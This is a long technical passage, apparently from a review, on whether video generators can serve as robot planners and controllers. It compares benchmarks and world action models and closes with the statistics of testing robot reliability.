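In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested video models as a way for a simulated agent to preview its plans. At each step, a policy proposes several plans, the video model generates a clip of each outcome, and a scoring program picks the most promising plan. The agent carries it out, looks again and repeats the process.

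The main evidence comes from a task in which the agent moves through a home to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an odd angle. Without a video model, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time. Previews from the open generator Wan 2.1 raised this to 58.3%. After further training on recordings that paired camera views with the agent's movements, the generator raised success to 62.6%.

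The same training raised Stable Video Diffusion, an older generator with about a tenth as many parameters, from 57.7% to 61.0%. The newer and larger Wan 2.2 scored 59.5% without such training. With more recordings, both Wan 2.1 and Stable Video Diffusion kept improving, and Wan 2.2 performed about as well as Wan 2.1 despite much more pretraining on web video. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data works better than upgrading the generator. They also found that success correlated more with how closely a model's predicted view after a movement matched the true one than with how attractive its pictures were.

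However, Runway's commercial Gen-4 had the highest score in the table, 64.8%, even though it was driven only by text and had no extra training. A good enough generator can evidently make up for missing action data when the action only moves a camera through a room.

Previews helped much less when the agent had to handle objects. A vision-language model alone succeeded in 44.5% of 200 attempts at four simulated robot-arm tasks, and the best video model raised that to 46.5%, or four more successes. Generators without action training made no difference or slightly lowered the score. With a weaker policy, the gain was much larger, from 24.0% to 44.7%. Previews may therefore help a robot avoid poor plans without improving good ones much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that contact is harder to predict than a change of view.

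#### Following a robot's movements

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 video models on tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 ranked highest for visual quality, and the 70 people who rated clips also gave them the highest marks for physical plausibility. The researchers then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the path of the robot's arm in each clip matched its path in the simulation. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 each scored 0.12, while Ctrl-World, a video model that takes robot actions as input, scored 0.48.

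That comparison favours Ctrl-World. It received the robot's actions, while the commercial models received only a sentence, which could describe many different paths of the arm. The team also trained models further on the robot data if their training code was available, which excluded the commercial ones. An arm that reaches a bottle by a different route may obey every physical law and still get a low score. The result shows that a sentence does not determine the robot's movement, but it is weak evidence that Veo has the physics wrong.

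A combined score for all the visual measures had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, but only 0.36 with success at planning a robot's actions. In the planning test, a second network turned each model's predicted video into motor commands. On a task with a bottle, the six video models succeeded 1–20% of the time, compared with 77% for π0.5.

The later version of the benchmark, by Jin and colleagues, moved to a real robot that had to pour water and wipe a table. Six video models each took two roles, generating practice data for another policy and planning the robot's actions directly. Of the 24 success rates, 14 were zero. The highest was 50%, for wiping the table, from a model that never succeeded at pouring when it planned the robot's actions. Each rate came from only 10 to 20 trials, so a model that scored zero could have a true success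 rate of several per cent, or up to a quarter if it had only ten trials, but the results were poor overall.

#### Turning a clip into motion

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, asked whether a robot could copy a generated video directly. Each generator received a picture of a simulated kitchen and an instruction, and produced a clip of a robot doing the task. The conversion then ran as follows:

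1. A program finds the gripper and the object in the first frame and tracks points on them through the clip.
2. Another network estimates the depth of each point, and the known camera position turns the flat tracks into paths through space.
3. The program compares how the gripper and the object move, and infers from this when the gripper closes and opens.
4. A simulated robot follows the resulting path, correcting itself whenever it strays too far from it.

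The benchmark has 101 tasks at three levels, from handling one object to completing several stages. Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall success rate, 16.5%, and Kling 3.0 was the only model to complete any multi-stage tasks. Veo 3.1 scored highest when AI judges rated how well a clip followed the instruction, but its clips succeeded on only 3.3% of the single-object tasks.

The paper's best-known figure is a correlation of −0.03 between AI judges' ratings of physical plausibility and actual success. The figure depends heavily on one model, LTX 2.3, which the judges ranked first for plausibility but which had the lowest success rate. Without it, the correlation among the remaining ten versions is about 0.54.

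Zhao and colleagues write that their human ratings confirm the pattern, but the averages in their tables suggest otherwise. People ranked LTX 2.3 last. Across all 11 model versions, human ratings of physical plausibility had a correlation of about 0.64 with success, and direct ratings of whether the robot would succeed had a correlation of about 0.88. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 11 points, but people seem to see much of what makes a clip workable that AI judges miss. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in AI judges, which gave full marks to 73.7% of the clips and hardly agreed with human ratings.

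Even when a video looks plausible, the robot usually fails the task. The version of NVIDIA's Cosmos Policy that people rated most plausible, at 4.25 out of 5, succeeded on 10% of the tasks. The raters gave it low marks for carrying out the instruction, so its robot may have moved convincingly without completing the task.

### What matching pixels teaches

A generated video can look realistic without being useful to a robot, probably because of how generators learn. In flow matching, training minimises the average squared error over the whole clip, so each part of the picture counts in proportion to its area, and most of that area is wall, table and floor.

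Suppose a camera sees a table one metre wide in a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels. Each pixel covers about 0.8 mm. If the generated gripper finger is 5 mm too far left, it is off by about 6 pixels. A finger 5 cm long is 64 pixels long in the picture, so the mistake changes one strip of 6.4 by 64 pixels on each side of the finger. That is

$$\frac{2\times 6.4\times 64}{1280\times 720}\approx 0.09\%$$

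of the frame. If those pixels are wrong by half the full brightness range, the average squared error is $0.0009\times 0.5^2\approx 0.0002$. Making the whole picture 1.5% too bright costs the same. No viewer would notice the brightness, but a 5 mm error can make the gripper miss a socket or pick up two layers of cloth instead of one.

Generators usually work on a compressed version of the clip, where one position often represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The 5 mm error is then smaller than the area one position covers, and compression does not give the gripper extra weight.

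Most training videos show people succeeding, so a network can keep its error low by making a towel rise whenever a hand closes near it, without learning how close the hand must be. Videos of failed grasps could correct this, because a towel left on the table differs from a lifted one in many pixels. Without that correction, this behavior would produce what Zhao and colleagues call phantom grasps, which, together with breakdowns in the arm's motion, account for most of the failures in their test.

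The best direct support comes from a simulated plug-insertion task in Jin and colleagues' benchmark. They extended three video models to predict touch images as well. Genie Envisioner's touch images were more similar to the true ones than Vidar's (0.46 against 0.28), yet Genie Envisioner never inserted the plug, while Vidar succeeded 70% of the time. Jin and colleagues think that success depends on small details such as the moment of contact. The third model had by far the highest similarity, 0.75, and succeeded every time, so similarity still matters to some extent. Because the test covered only three models, the case for the pixel explanation rests more on the arithmetic than on experiment.

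Matching pixels does not make the physics unlearnable. If the training data includes the robot's actions, knowing the action is the best way to predict exactly where the gripper will be, so even a small penalty keeps pushing the network in the right direction. This may be why extra action data helped so much in the home-exploration task. Jin and colleagues also let policies practise inside video models that take actions as input. On a simulated task of pressing a bell, success rose from 43.75% to 75% after practice in the best of these models, compared with 87.3% after practice in the simulator itself. (Engineers also use such models to grade policies, which makes different demands on them.)

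### Is the video wrong, or the conversion?

A defender of video generators can reply that these tests measure the conversion from video to robot movements as much as the video. If the conversion program misjudges depth by 3 cm, the robot will miss the cup, however good the video was.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the conversion itself contributes to failure by recording successful robot runs in the simulator and converting those videos in the same way. The robot then succeeded on 60.4% of the tasks. When the simulator supplied the true depth instead of an estimate, success rose to 98.1%. The conversion therefore fails for about two in five videos of successful runs, almost entirely because of depth. Even with those failures, the recorded videos led to far more successes than videos from the best generator, which reached 16.5%.

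The gap varies a lot with the number of objects in the task. With a single object, the recorded videos succeeded 76.5% of the time and Seedance's clips 15.1%. With two or more objects, the recorded videos succeeded 38.1% of the time and Seedance's clips 21.4%, so the conversion accounts for more of the failures in those tasks than the generator does.

Even this control probably overstates how well the conversion works on generated clips. Zhao and colleagues adapted the depth network to recorded robot videos, which generated clips may not resemble. The conversion also relies on knowing where the camera is, so if the camera drifts in a generated clip, as it often does in films, the calculated path will be wrong even when the motion in the clip is perfect. Some of the gap between 16.5% and 60.4% may therefore come from the camera and the look of the clip. Phantom grasps, however, are faults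 in the video itself that no conversion could repair.

To test whether the look was the main problem, Zhao and colleagues trained Wan 2.2 further on other recordings from the same simulated kitchens. The clips looked more like robot footage and the paths came closer to the true ones, but the success rate stayed between 4% and 5%.

In the tests by Shang and by Jin, a separate network is trained to turn each video model's output into commands, so a low score can come from either the video model or the network. Jin and colleagues checked the network on one task, adjusting a bottle, by giving it the true future frames. It succeeded 66% of the time, against 32% without future frames and 33% with the frames in shuffled order, so it can use a correct prediction. They report no equivalent check on the real robot, so some of the zero scores there may come from the network or the hardware.

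*World-in-World* needs no conversion, since the policy proposes the actions and the video model only shows their results. Conversion therefore cannot explain why the gain on object handling in that study was only two percentage points over the stronger policy. The gain could also have been small because none of the proposed plans was good, in which case even a perfect preview could not have helped, or because the scoring program misread the clips.

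The reply is therefore partly right about the low success rates in *Dream.exe* and could be largely right about those on the real robot. It does not explain the results of the physical-law tests, which involve no robot, or the clips in which objects move without being gripped. Seedance and Wan 2.7 had no robot-specific training from the team, yet a simulated robot copying their clips completed about a fifth of the tasks with several objects. Those generators must have learned roughly where a hand should go and in what order, which a policy could use if something else supplied the precise contact.

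## Turning video generators into robot controllers

Once a video generator has learned roughly where a hand should go, engineers can train it further on robot recordings or give it only part of the job, so the robot does not have to copy a generated clip blindly. Many teams did this in 2026, and their results are the best evidence against the claim that progress in visual generation does not transfer directly to robots.

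In *Position*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) proposed using video generators as planners, agents and simulators in robotics and other fields. Video records things about the physical world that are hard to put into words. The internet holds plenty of both video and text, and a network can learn from either by predicting what comes next. Language models were already doing useful work in the world, while video generation was still largely confined to entertainment.

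For robots, the case rests on how little is left to learn. To predict video well, a network has to learn how things move, and it can do that from far more footage than any robot will ever record. Only a translation from motion to motor commands remains. Let $o$ be the current observation, $l$ the instruction, $v$ the future video and $a$ an action chunk. Then

$$p(a\mid o,l)=\int p(v\mid o,l)\,p(a\mid o,v)\,dv.$$

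A video generator supplies the first factor. The second is inverse dynamics, finding the action that leads from one situation to the next. Suppose a video has 5 frames a second and the motors take 30 commands a second. If the gripper is 4 cm further right in the next frame, each of the six commands must move it about 6.7 mm. The calculation is the same whether the gripper is heading for a towel or a cup, so a model can learn it from almost any recording of the robot in motion.

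Inverse dynamics can recover some of what video leaves out, such as the command to close the fingers completely, which keeps a robot's grip on a towel. A network trained on the robot's own commands can learn to send this one because it appears in the training data whenever the fingers hold cloth.

### Generating a video first and inferring the actions

UniPi (Du et al., 2023) is an early form of this idea. Its video generator takes a picture and an instruction and produces a clip of the robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics network then infers the commands that would move the robot from each frame to the next, and the robot executes them.

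Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Veo-Act*, using Google's Veo 3.1 and a simulated arm whose hand has 12 joints. The robot had to pick up a named object and put it in a container. In 76 of 180 trials (42%), the hand reached the right object before touching a wrong one, but the robot completed the task only four times. The team found that the robot often could not get a stable grip, and that the generated hands sometimes changed shape or touched objects in impossible ways. The labels may also have contributed, because the inverse dynamics network learned the positions the hand had reached, and a hand that only moves to the pictured position touches an object without squeezing it.

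The same approach works much better if the generator has been trained on recordings of the robot and makes a new prediction for each action chunk. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark et al., 2026) built such a policy for a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, using DROID, a public collection of 95,000 robot recordings from 564 scenes. In places that were not in the training data, the real robot succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, including 14 of 20 attempts to fold a towel.

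*Action Images* (Zhen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the central difficulty is a gap between video generalisation and policy generalisation. A model may produce plausible frames of an unfamiliar kitchen and still fail to act in it. The paper attributes this gap to the separate network that turns video features into commands, which also has to generalise and often fails in new surroundings. The paper's solution is to draw the actions as pictures, so that the video generator can produce them itself.

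Each command to the robot consists of seven numbers, which give the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. A program converts the first six into three points in space, one at the gripper and two a short distance from it, in directions that turn with the gripper. It draws these points as red, green and blue blobs from the viewpoints of two cameras. The brightness of the blue background shows how far the gripper is open. The generator learns to produce the video of these blobs alongside the ordinary video.

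To recover a command, the program finds the centre of a blob in the main view, which fixes a line running out from that camera. It then tests points along the line and keeps the one that best matches the blob in the other view. If it tests 200 points between 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, neighbouring points are about 5 mm apart, which is precise enough for handling a towel but coarse for inserting a plug. Zhen and colleagues report the highest success rates in their comparison on tasks without demonstrations, both in simulation and on a real robot. The drawings make the translation easier, but the generator still has to train on action data from robot recordings.

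### Learning video and actions together

A world action model (WAM) learns to predict future video and robot actions together, and is usually built on a video generator. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) presents DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter WAM developed at NVIDIA from the open video generator Wan 2.1. DreamZero refines noise into a short video clip and a matching chunk of actions at the same time. Each chunk covers 1.6 seconds, or 48 commands on the team's two-armed AgiBot G1 robot.

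After the robot carries out a chunk of actions, DreamZero replaces the frames it predicted with real camera images before predicting the next chunk. This keeps errors from building up as they do in long generated videos.

The team collected about 500 hours of teleoperation in 22 homes, shops, offices and other places, choosing variety over repetition. They then tested the robot in new places with new objects. On familiar kinds of task, DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress, a measure that gives credit for partial completion, while the best VLA averaged 27.4%. On ten tasks missing from the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the best VLA 16.3%. VLAs with no robot training before those 500 hours stayed below 1% on the new tasks.

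Complete successes were rarer. On a single Franka arm, DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts at new tasks, while NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 finished 5 and π0.5 finished 3. DreamZero clearly outperformed both VLAs, but it still failed more than three quarters of its attempts.

DreamZero also needs a lot of computing power. On one graphics processor, a straightforward version took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Software improvements and special training cut this to 150 ms, though this was on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre units. The last speedup, cutting the refinement steps from four to one, lowered progress on a table-clearing task from 83% to 74%.

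LingBot-VA, from the Chinese company Robbyant, predicts the next piece of video, infers the action that leads there, and then uses both to predict further. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the paper on version 2.0, argues that generators designed for making films are inherently inadequate for robots. Such generators compress video in a way that preserves appearance rather than meaning. They usually refine all frames together, whereas a robot has only past frames to work from. Ordinary video training also does not teach how actions change the world.

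The team therefore trained a new model from the start, and gave unlabelled web video a substitute for action labels. Let $z_t$ be the compressed version of one piece of video and $z_{t+1}$ the next. One network reduces the change between them to a few numbers $\ell_t$, and a second network has to rebuild the next piece from the first:

$$\ell_t=q(z_t,z_{t+1}),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=K_t z_t+\delta_t.$$

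The second network computes $K_t$ and $\delta_t$ from $\ell_t$. The matrix $K_t$ moves parts of the picture around, and $\delta_t$ adds changes that moving those parts cannot produce. Because $\ell_t$ is too small to hold a whole picture, it has to encode mainly what changed. This "latent action" is not a motor command, and it can also reflect camera movement, so the model still needs robot data to connect it to the motors. Robbyant reports that the model can adapt to a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations, with a peak execution rate of 225 Hz.

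### Does a robot need to imagine the future?

Generating video while the robot works is slow, so it matters whether the robot benefits from the imagined clip itself or from what the network learned by practising prediction. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, designed a policy to separate the two. During training, the network learns to predict both video and actions, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}},$$

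where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the video part. The part that produces actions sees the current image but never the future frames. On the robot, the program therefore skips video generation and runs the large video network once per chunk, on the current image alone.

The Fast-WAM paper compares its model with two versions that predict future video while acting and one trained without video prediction. All four started from the same video generator, Wan 2.2.

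| Version | RoboTwin, two-armed tasks | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no imagined future | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Imagines video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Imagines video first, then infers actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Fast-WAM without video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating video of the future before acting changed the success rate by at most 1.2 points in either direction, while leaving video prediction out of training lowered it by 4 to 8 points. The difference was greater on a real two-armed robot that learned to fold towels from 60 hours of demonstrations. Without video prediction in training, its success rate fell to 10%, far below the other versions. Fast-WAM took 190 ms per computation, compared with 810 ms for the version that generated video first. But a π0.5 policy with its usual robot pretraining folded towels more reliably and faster than any of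 these versions.

Eight months later, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same generator and the same size of action network, and also tested in unfamiliar places. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, they found almost no difference either. After training on DROID, however, their version of Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of simulated trials in new environments, while the version that imagined the future succeeded in 96.7%. On the real robot, the success rates were 13.3% and 80.0%. When told to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. It sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp.

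Kapoor and colleagues then looked for a way to get the benefit without generating the clip. In flow matching, each block of noise leads to one particular clip, and a program can also run the process in reverse to find the noise that belongs to a given clip. They trained the video network to make the journey in either direction in a single jump. Their policy, iWAM, learns as follows:

1. The network takes the real future from a demonstration and jumps back to the noise that would have produced it.
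2. It starts a jump forward from that noise, and the program keeps the intermediate results of the calculation.
3. A smaller network learns to turn those intermediate results into the demonstrator's actions.

On the robot, the program starts from random noise, runs the video network once and passes the intermediate results to the smaller network, without producing a finished clip. The real robot succeeded in 85.0% of trials, about as often as when the program generated the full clip, and the computation took roughly a sixth of the time.

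When the team skipped the jump back to the right noise and trained with random noise instead, success in the simulated DROID tasks fell below 3%. With random noise, the imagined future may not match the demonstration. If the demonstrator folds a towel from the left but the imagined robot folds it from the right, the smaller network has to produce actions for one plan from a description of the other. Random noise worked just as well on LIBERO, because the demonstrations there hardly differ from each other. By the team's measure, imagined and demonstrated futures were more than ten times further apart on DROID than on LIBERO.

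This helps explain why Pan and colleagues found little benefit in a policy's ability to choose between several movements. They mostly tested single tasks with similar demonstrations, and that ability seems to matter more when the training data covers hundreds of places.

A poor copy of Fast-WAM would exaggerate the difference, and Kapoor's team had its own method to promote. But other groups also found Fast-WAM weak in unfamiliar settings. In Veo-Act, Zhang and colleagues gave Fast-WAM 60 simulated trials with confusing objects, and it did not complete a grasp in any of them. Learning to predict video therefore seems to provide most of the benefit when the task resembles the training data. In new surroundings, the robot also has to commit to one future, though it does not need to picture it in detail.

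### Letting a generator plan and another policy grasp

Veo 3.1's clips usually led the hand towards the right object and failed at the grasp, so Zhang and colleagues divided the work. Their Veo-Act system runs in three stages:

1. Veo generates one clip of the whole task from a camera picture and the instruction, which takes 48.7 seconds.
2. An inverse dynamics network converts the clip into a queue of arm and hand positions, which takes another 10 seconds.
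3. The robot follows the queue while the same network watches the real camera images and estimates whether the hand has begun to interact with an object. Once that estimate stays high for a short time, π0.5 takes over and finishes the job.

On a real arm with a 12-joint hand, Veo-Act succeeded in 38 of 48 trials, against 12 for π0.5 alone. The researchers chose settings where VLAs tend to fail, with pairs of similar objects, distracting objects in the way, and instructions such as picking the blue cube closest to the tomato. In two of the three simulated versions without the distracting object, π0.5 succeeded in 58 of 60 trials and Veo-Act in 56. The generator mainly helps by finding the right object and the way to it.

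Across three simulated settings with distracting objects, Veo-Act failed in 28 of 90 trials. The generated clip caused 21 of those failures, for instance by showing an invented object, the wrong object or a badly deformed hand. Only six came from the phase in which π0.5 handled the object. The minute of preparation also limits the method to scenes that stay still that long, because Veo never revises its plan.

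### Generated videos as training data

Engineers can also use a video generator to make training data before the robot starts. They train the generator on recordings of the robot, have it produce clips of new tasks in new places, and use inverse dynamics to add the missing actions. They then train the robot's policy on these artificial demonstrations as well as real ones. Ye and colleagues credit DreamGen (Jang and colleagues, 2025) with showing that this can produce data for behaviour and surroundings absent from the original recordings.

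A video model's speed hardly matters when it generates practice data for another policy, because that faster policy controls the robot and engineers can discard bad clips beforehand. The danger is phantom grasps, because a policy trained on the commands inferred from them learns to miss. This may partly explain why video models gave poor results in Jin and colleagues' real-robot tests, which also used them to generate practice data for another policy.

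### Comparisons with VLAs

The table gives results for five systems, each against π0.5 in the same test. All five robots worked in places or on tasks new to them. *ZimaBlue* is the policy that divides its work between a slow and a fast network. Video Prediction Policy 2, from the Chinese company Robotera and several universities, predicts eight seconds of video in one step and draws two seconds of action from it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on the same data as Video Prediction Policy 2 to compare the two.

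| System and tester | Robot and test | Robot data | Success | π0.5 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, Ye and colleagues | Franka arm, 20 new tasks | DROID | 22.5% | 7.5% | 150–350 ms |
| DreamZero, *ZimaBlue* | Franka arm, 12 tasks | DROID | 53.6% | 54.4% | not given |
| ZimaBlue, *ZimaBlue* | the same 12 tasks | DROID and 6,000 hours from several robots | 77.8% | 54.4% | 146 ms |
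| iWAM, Kapoor and colleagues | simulated Franka arm, 3 tasks | DROID | 91.7% | 65.0% | a sixth of full imagination |
| Veo-Act, Zhang and colleagues | arm with 12-joint hand, 48 trials | 550,000 pairs of frames, plus π0.5's training | 79% | 25% | 59 s once, then 379 ms per step |
| Video Prediction Policy 2, Guo and colleagues | two-armed ALOHA robot, 10 kinds of task | recordings from over 20 kinds of robot | 58.5% | 40.0% | 220 ms |

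In every row but one, a team tested its own system, and that system won. The exception is the ZimaBlue team's test of DreamZero against π0.5, which used the versions their makers had released after training on DROID. The two scored less than one point apart, a gap too small to be meaningful with ten trials for most tasks. The tie is still a respectable result for DreamZero, because π0.5 had learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data before training on DROID, while DreamZero had started from a video generator.

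The gap is also smaller on simulated benchmarks than in the teams' own robot tests. On RoboTwin, ZimaBlue scored 94.5% and the best VLA in *ZimaBlue*'s comparison scored 93.9%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes camera angles, lighting and layouts, ZimaBlue scored 86.7%, π0.5 85.2%, LingBot-VA 69.5% and Fast-WAM 51.5%. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's VLA came first.

WAMs have therefore caught up with VLAs and may be ahead of them in unfamiliar surroundings, often with less robot data. But none of these results comes from a neutral group's test of the two families, and most of the margins are based on a few dozen trials.

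### What video teaches and what the robot data adds

*ZimaBlue* tests this most clearly because it changes only the data used before the final training on DROID. Without any of that earlier data, the robot succeeded in 36.1% of trials on the 12 tasks. Adding 6,000 hours of recordings with actions from several kinds of robot raised the success rate to 46.1%. Adding 60,000 hours of first-person video, without actions, raised it to 66.9%, and 120,000 hours raised it to 77.8%.

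The robot recordings made the largest difference in tasks that depend on contact, such as closing a microwave door, which went from no successes in ten attempts to nine. Video helped with tasks with several stages, such as moving two slices of bread to a plate, which went from four successes to ten. It also made the robot much less sensitive to its surroundings. On four tasks with flashing lights, unfamiliar tablecloths or clutter, doubling the video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours raised the success rate from 35.0% to 57.5%, compared with a gain of five points on the ordinary tasks.

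The gains came from footage of hands at work, the kind that companies now pay people to record. General web video was not enough to produce them, since the baseline started from Wan 2.2, which had already trained on a vast amount of it.

Guo and colleagues found the same thing by evaluating the clips themselves. They gave generators 50 pictures of robot scenes with instructions and had an AI judge decide whether each clip followed the instruction. Wan 2.1 succeeded in 4% of clips, compared with 32% when the pictures showed human hands. After further training on videos of manipulation with detailed captions, the same network reached 90% for robots and 80% for human hands. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, more than four times as large, reached 78% and 70%. AI judges are unreliable on physical details, but whether the robot picked up the right object is easier to judge, and the team also had people compare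 the clips in pairs.

The captions had to match the clips. In one variant, the network was trained on fixed-length clips instead of complete actions, so a caption about folding a towel could accompany a clip that showed only the reach for it. That variant followed instructions in just 42% of the robot scenes.

Controlling a robot also requires knowledge of its body, which a model can learn from surprisingly little data. Ye and colleagues adapted DreamZero to a different two-armed robot using 30 minutes of recordings, and it could still follow instructions about objects absent from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. Both robots had two-fingered grippers, and the researchers expect robots with more joints to need more data. Zhang and colleagues' trouble with a 12-joint hand also suggests this.

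Adding video with no recorded actions also seemed to help DreamZero. Its average progress on nine new tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with 12 minutes of video of people doing them, and to 55.4% with 20 minutes of video from another robot. But the standard errors were between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so either gain on its own could be due to chance.

Precision is harder to learn from video. Ye and colleagues write that DreamZero remains weak at tasks that need accuracy finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key, though they also cite a video-based policy with promising results at millimetre tolerances. None of the policies in the table uses touch readings. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world action model" over "video action model" because a future version could predict touch or force as well as pictures, but it would need recordings of touch, and very few exist.

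### Will better generators make better robots?

Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures begin in the predicted video, and that the robot carries out whatever the video shows. They conclude that a better video generator would directly improve the robot's performance. Their comparison of two model sizes supports this. On simple pick-and-place tasks, a version with 14 billion parameters made 50% average progress and one with 5 billion made 21%, because the smaller one's videos more often showed things that were not there. VLAs of the same two sizes, trained on the same data, made no progress.

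But the visual quality of a generator's video is a poor guide to how well it will control a robot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Veo 3.1 with ByteDance's newer Seedance 2.5, successes rose from 14 to 15 in one simulated setting and fell from 28 to 27 in another. Guo and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter network followed instructions better than a much larger one because of its training data. Size can't explain its advantage over Wan 2.1 either, since the two are the same network with different training. A new video generator gives robot builders a better starting point, but they still have to retrain it on hands and grippers at work, and then teach it the commands for their own machine.

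## Reliability, and what it costs to test a robot

In the tests of video-based controllers, a robot did well if it completed half its trials in an unfamiliar place. Customers expect a much higher success rate, and how much higher depends on the task.

### How much error a task allows

The tolerance of a task is the range of results that still count as success. It is about 2 cm for a folded towel and far less for a plug. A request for a picture has a very wide tolerance because many different pictures satisfy it.

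The user can also choose among several results. Suppose half of a generator's pictures are good enough and it makes four at a time. The chance that at least one of the four is good is

$$1-0.5^4\approx 94\%,$$

so a generator that fails half the time still satisfies most of its users. A robot that fails half the time drops every second plate, and a broken plate stays broken. Some robots do compare several plans before they move, by generating a video of each, but the choice is only as good as the prediction.

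Generalist likens its robot models to early language models. GPT-3 became good enough to pay for itself at certain jobs, such as writing advertising copy, and each later model added more jobs. The comparison leaves out how much failure each job tolerates. A copywriter can throw away nine drafts and use the tenth, but a robot packing phones, one of GEN-1's best tasks, has to get every phone into its box.

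### Fifty steps in a row

Loading a dishwasher might take 50 grasps and placements. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps fail independently, the robot completes all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

To finish 99% of its 50-step jobs, a robot can fail only about once in 5,000 steps. This problem is separate from compounding error because a single failed step is enough to spoil the job, even if the mistake doesn't grow.

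The formula underestimates the robot's success rate if failures cluster. Suppose the robot never fails in half of all kitchens and fails at 2% of steps in the other half. It still succeeds at 99% of steps on average, but it finishes the 50-step job 68% of the time.

A robot that can retry failed steps is much more likely to finish a long job. If a grasp works nine times in ten and the robot has three attempts, all three fail only once in a thousand, and the 50-step job succeeds 95% of the time instead of 0.5%. 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a humanoid running Figure's Helix 2.5 model misses an object on the floor, changes its angle and tries again.

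Some failures are final, however. Let $q$ be the share of failed attempts that the robot cannot undo or does not notice. Each attempt then ends in success, in a final failure or in another attempt, and with unlimited attempts the step succeeds with probability

$$s=\frac{p}{p+q(1-p)}.$$

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p=0.9$ and the robot retries whenever it can, it finishes 95% of its 50-step jobs when one failure in a hundred can't be recovered from, 58% when one in ten can't, and 7% when half can't. Retrying therefore helps a robot that folds towels much more than one that handles glasses, because a dropped towel can be picked up in a few seconds but a dropped glass may break.

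The robot also has to recognise that it has failed. It is uncertain whether AI models can judge this reliably, and *FailBench* (2026) tests their ability to do so. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measures recovery from failure on a low-cost robot arm, and separates failures to understand the instruction or scene from failures to carry out the movement. Retries and careful adjustments take time. In Figure's videos, folding four towels took more than five minutes.

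### One bit per trial

Most robot tests record only whether the robot succeeded, so each trial yields at most one bit of information. If the true success rate is $p$, the rate measured over $N$ trials typically misses it by the standard error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The table gives this for a robot that succeeds half the time, with trials of 30 seconds.

| Trials | Standard error | Time on one robot |
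|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 5 points | 50 minutes |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 21 hours |
| 250,000 | 0.1 points | 87 days |

Comparing two policies is harder, because both success rates are uncertain. With 20 trials each, the standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points, so a policy can easily look 10 or 15 percentage points better than an equally good rival. Tests of this size are still common. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict* (October 2026) used 20 real trials per task, but scored each trial out of eight points, awarded for objects picked up and put down correctly. The basic policy earned between 80 and 124 of the 160 points on each of the four tasks. These scores are more informative than 20 passes or failures, but less informative than 160 separate trials, because a robot cannot earn points for putting down an object it never picked up.

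Near 100%, the standard error becomes misleading, since a robot with no failures would seem to have no uncertainty at all. Engineers can instead calculate how likely a perfect run would be if the robot were only just good enough. A robot that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time completes $N$ trials in a row with probability $0.999^N$, which falls to 5% at

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

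Demonstrating 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 30 seconds each, they take 25 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

To have a reasonable chance of passing, the robot also has to be more reliable than the 99.9% being tested. A robot that is exactly 99.9% reliable would get through the 3,000 trials without a failure only one time in twenty. For an even chance, it could fail no more than about once in 4,300 trials on average.

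Those 25 hours cover one task in one setting. Testing 100 household tasks in 20 homes this way would take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years for a robot running day and night. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after retraining the network, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded.

Thirty seconds per trial is also optimistic, because somebody has to reset the scene. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers of OpenVLA, an earlier robot model, who needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. At that rate, 3,000 trials take 120 hours.

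Eric Jang's account of his time at Google describes how this limited research. On BC-Z, a project in which a robot arm followed instructions in ordinary language, each trial took about 30 seconds, and an operator could run about 300 a day before needing a break. A team of ten could run 3,000 a day, which gave a standard error of roughly one point but let the researchers test only one idea a day. They had no practical way to detect a gain of 0.1 point, though gains of 0.1 to 1 point had been an important source of progress in computer vision.

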